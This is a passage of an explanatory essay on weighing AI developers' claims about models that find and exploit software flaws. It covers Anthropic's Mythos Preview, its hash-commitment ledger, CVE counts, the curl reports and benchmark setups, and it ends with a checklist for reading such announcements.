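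The 94.2% has a similar limitation. Cornelißen points out that it covers only about 17% of the candidates and doesn't show how many of the rest are real. It also counts a flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. A duplicate of a real flaw is still real, so duplicates reduce the number of distinct flaws without making the model's reports less accurate. The growing number of duplicates therefore shouldn't have lowered the rate, though VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity thought it should have.

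The dashboard covers findings since 1 November 2025, nearly four months before Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and includes the work of other Claude models. The November totals therefore don't show what Mythos Preview achieved alone.

### Hash commitments

Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence in April, because a description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It used hash commitments instead, which rely on the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a model's weights:

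1. Anthropic saves a report on a flaw, or a working exploit, as a file.
2. It computes the file's fingerprint, a string of characters, with a public formula called SHA-3.
3. It publishes the string and keeps the file secret. The string doesn't reveal what is in the file.
4. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the published file through SHA-3. If the result matches the earlier string, this is the file Anthropic had at the time, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same string.

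The April post contains 15 of these strings, two of which stand for attacks on web browsers. If Anthropic reveals one of these attacks, and it matches its string and works on the browser as it was on 7 April, then Anthropic must have had a working attack on an unfixed browser that day. Such evidence would be very hard to fake.

That would not show who wrote the attack. A skilled employee could have written it, or helped the model at a difficult point, and the string would look just as convincing. It also would not show the cost. The run in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total, and could not have known beforehand which would succeed. Until Anthropic reveals a file, the string proves even less, because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the file could be empty.

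To let outsiders check more of its claims, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its plan before it starts searching for flaws. The plan would list the projects, the number of runs and the budget. After the search, the developer could publish a hash of the record of every run, including the failures. Once it released the plan and the record, readers could calculate a success rate and a cost per flaw, and check the record for human help. They would still have to trust that the record was complete.

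Anthropic extended the method in May with its ledger. According to Anthropic's guide to the dashboard, each entry is the fingerprint of a document that contains the project, the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings at the time. Anthropic therefore can't quietly change those ratings later. The document has no field for the model that found the flaw, the instructions it received or the cost.

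Anthropic also promises in the guide never to remove a fingerprint. Without that rule, a company could commit to hundreds of doubtful findings, reveal the good ones and delete the rest. Anthropic instead marks abandoned entries as withdrawn, and it had 419 of these by November. Not all of them are false alarms, because editing a report gives it a new fingerprint and Anthropic withdraws the old one.

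Few of the ledger's entries are open. In June, Garrity found 27 fixed and published, while ten others were still secret after the usual 90-day limit (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so these delays did not necessarily break it. By September, Garrity could see the project names for 202 fixed findings. Anthropic reveals a project's name only when it opens an entry, so it had opened at least that many. In November, the ledger had 217 fixed findings, about 3% of all entries.

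Anthropic used a different version of SHA-3 for the ledger, so the ledger's strings can't match those of 15 April, and readers have to check the April strings separately. Anthropic promised to replace each April string with a link to the file within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws it had reported by launch day, that deadline was 20 August at the latest.

A commitment proves only that a file existed by the time its string became public. According to the dashboard, the "date committed" can be earlier than that, and Anthropic has added entries in large batches. To find out when a string first appeared, readers need an independent copy of the page, such as one from a web archive.

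### What public records of flaws can show

Software makers and researchers record many known flaws in a shared public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. Sceptics searched it soon after the launch. In mid-April, VulnCheck found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic and 40 that credited its researchers, but only one that named Project Glasswing.

This was weak evidence against Anthropic. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, so a week after the launch the catalogue would have been almost empty whether the claim was true or false. VulnCheck's count had grown to 442 by November, but it is also incomplete, because maintainers can fix a flaw without asking for a number and a partner that fixes its own product doesn't have to credit Anthropic.

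Epoch AI counted every high- or critical-severity flaw recorded for 21 notable organisations, whoever found it. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected both figures to rise further, because flaws often enter the catalogue some time after their discovery.

The increase coincides with Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's credits for partners and similar funding from OpenAI. If the organisations had tripled their spending on searches and each flaw had cost the same to find as before, the count would have tripled without a better model. Nobody has published what they spent. It would help to compare these organisations with similar ones that had money and older models but no access to Mythos Preview.

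One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to a fair comparison, because each model got one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. But IAPS estimated that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use. If that also held for this test, a buyer who wanted only crashes of these kinds might have gotten more for their money by running Opus 4.6 several times.

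The result was different for serious attacks. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. More runs of Opus 4.6 might eventually have succeeded, but the test provides no evidence that they would have been a cheap substitute for Mythos Preview. This matches the benchmarks, where Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

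The ledger also contains evidence that people without Anthropic's reports could find some of the same flaws. In September, Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of the 18 may not be independent discoveries, because a maintainer can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting old code. Anthropic's slow reporting also gave others more time to find the flaws first.

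Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mainly at judging which ones mattered and raising fewer false alarms. Schneier goes further and says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows.

### False alarms and the curl reports

False alarms matter because people have to check every report. Cloudflare's team considered Mythos Preview's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, but noted that it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Both partners had access to the model and the expertise to judge its results. But Anthropic chose them and gave them credits, and they didn't publish enough for readers to check their impressions. Mozilla's reservation about new kinds of flaw makes its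 praise more believable, since a company that only wanted to please Anthropic could have left it out.

The tools used with the model partly explain the low rate of false alarms. Many of the flaws are memory errors, which a standard program called Address Sanitizer can confirm by detecting when another program misuses its memory. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real, so a low rate of false alarms on memory errors is not new. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no equally reliable check for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

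The curl project had a worse experience, with only one real vulnerability among the five reports it received in May. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts three as false positives and one as a genuine bug that had no effect on security. According to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*, lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

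The result is unlikely to be bad luck, even though five reports are a tiny sample. If 90.6% of the model's reports were real flaws in every codebase, the chance of at most one real flaw in five reports would be less than 1 in 2,000. More likely, accuracy depends on the code. A heavily checked program has few flaws left, so a larger share of a scanner's reports will be wrong. Epoch AI notes that the curl maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were. Four is a small number for a whole codebase, but it was 80% of the reports. Readers therefore need to know whether a claim of "few false alarms" refers to the number of false alarms or their share of all reports.

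Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 more vulnerabilities, one of them significant enough for the project to bring the release forward. Unless programmers introduced all 22 after the spring, curl still had vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had missed. Other tools had missed them too, so this doesn't make Mythos Preview worse than those tools, but it does mean that one scan can't show a program is safe.

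Curl received another 45 reports from Anthropic in November, and the maintainers had rejected most of those they had assessed by early that month. These reports are poor evidence about Mythos because they came from Anthropic's free scanning service, and Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he doesn't think the company officially says which model the service uses.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

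The startup AISLE raised a different doubt when it reported that small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If small models could do the same work, anyone could already have had the ability Anthropic was restricting.

Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has selected is only the last step in finding one. To find the OpenBSD flaw, Mythos Preview had to search the whole project, with no guarantee that it contained a flaw. An AI agent first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the search started with the highest-rated files. A tester who gives a model the right piece of code has already done that search and has also, in effect, signalled that the code is suspect.

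An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small blocks of code), five of which contain a serious flaw, and two models can each recognise four of the five.

| Invented example | Careless model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions it recognises | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sound functions it wrongly flags | 10% | 0.1% |
| False alarms in the whole program | About 1,000 | About 10 |

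The models would score the same on a test that contained only the five flawed functions. In real use, the careless model would raise 250 false alarms for each real flaw. A better test would also include many sound functions and corrected versions of the flawed ones. A model that still reports the flaw in a corrected version has failed to distinguish the two versions.

A reasonable argument supports AISLE's side. Small models are cheap, so a defender can run them on every function in turn, and Epoch AI notes that many defenders can search in parallel. The extra false alarms would matter less if a tool could reject them automatically. For memory errors, AddressSanitizer can do this once somebody has an input that makes the program fail. But finding that input can be the hard part, and doing so is close to the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

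AISLE has also found flaws outside such demonstrations. Garrity reports that AISLE discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. So Mythos Preview was not the only way to find a flaw in important, well-studied software. But AISLE's staff and tools may have contributed a great deal, so the case doesn't settle whether a small model could have found the flaw alone.

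### What general release makes possible

Once a model is on general sale, anyone, including people with no ties to the developer, can pay to run a public coding, mathematics or reasoning benchmark on it and publish the score without permission. They can also run tests that the developer didn't report. If several groups get the same result, a mistake by one of them matters less. Outsiders can't make these checks with a benchmark whose questions are private, such as Anthropic's crash test.

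Running the most important cyber tests on publicly available models also works badly. Because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, running ExploitBench on it would mostly measure the filters and the weaker model. A low score would neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra create the same problem. Approved security teams can test more of what the models can do, and an unfavourable result from one would be especially informative because the developer controls their access.

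Members of the public can still test whether defenders needed Mythos Preview to find the flaws it found. The dashboard lists about 95 public CVE records, with the affected projects. A tester could give an older model the unpatched version of each program and the same short instruction to find a vulnerability, and allow it a fixed number of runs. The older model should have finished training before the flaw became public, so that the answer isn't in its training data. Repeating the thousand OpenBSD runs with Opus 4.6 would cost less than $4,000, based on IAPS's estimate of the price difference. If the older model found most of the flaws, the improvement would have come mainly from the money and organisation behind the search.

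A model can get two very different legitimate scores on the same test, even when no safeguard interferes. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the score, but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

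The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. A headline comparing this with Astra's 100%, which came from a different setup, would put OpenAI 21 points ahead, but Anthropic leads by almost nine points when both models use the standard setup.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The 100% better shows what the model can do with tools that suit it, which is what matters for judging how dangerous or useful it could be. To compare Astra with models that took the test under the same conditions, the 70.3% is more useful. Readers can't make that comparison if an announcement gives only the 100%.

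### A checklist for reading an announcement

1. **What exactly can the model do?** "Better at cybersecurity" could mean finding flaws, writing exploits or completing a whole attack.
2. **Did people count the results or estimate them?** For an estimate, look for the number reviewed, the total, and how the company chose the sample.
3. **Who decided that a result was real or serious?** A maintainer with no stake in the model is a better judge than the model or a contractor paid by its developer.
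4. **What did the search cost, including the failures?** A cheap success may be one of a thousand attempts.
5. **Did the old model get the same chance?** Compare the budget, tools and number of attempts before comparing the scores.
6. **Which version took the test?** It may be an early checkpoint, or a model without the safeguards that customers get.
7. **When will the missing evidence appear?** Write down the date the company promises, save a copy of the page, and look again when the date has passed.
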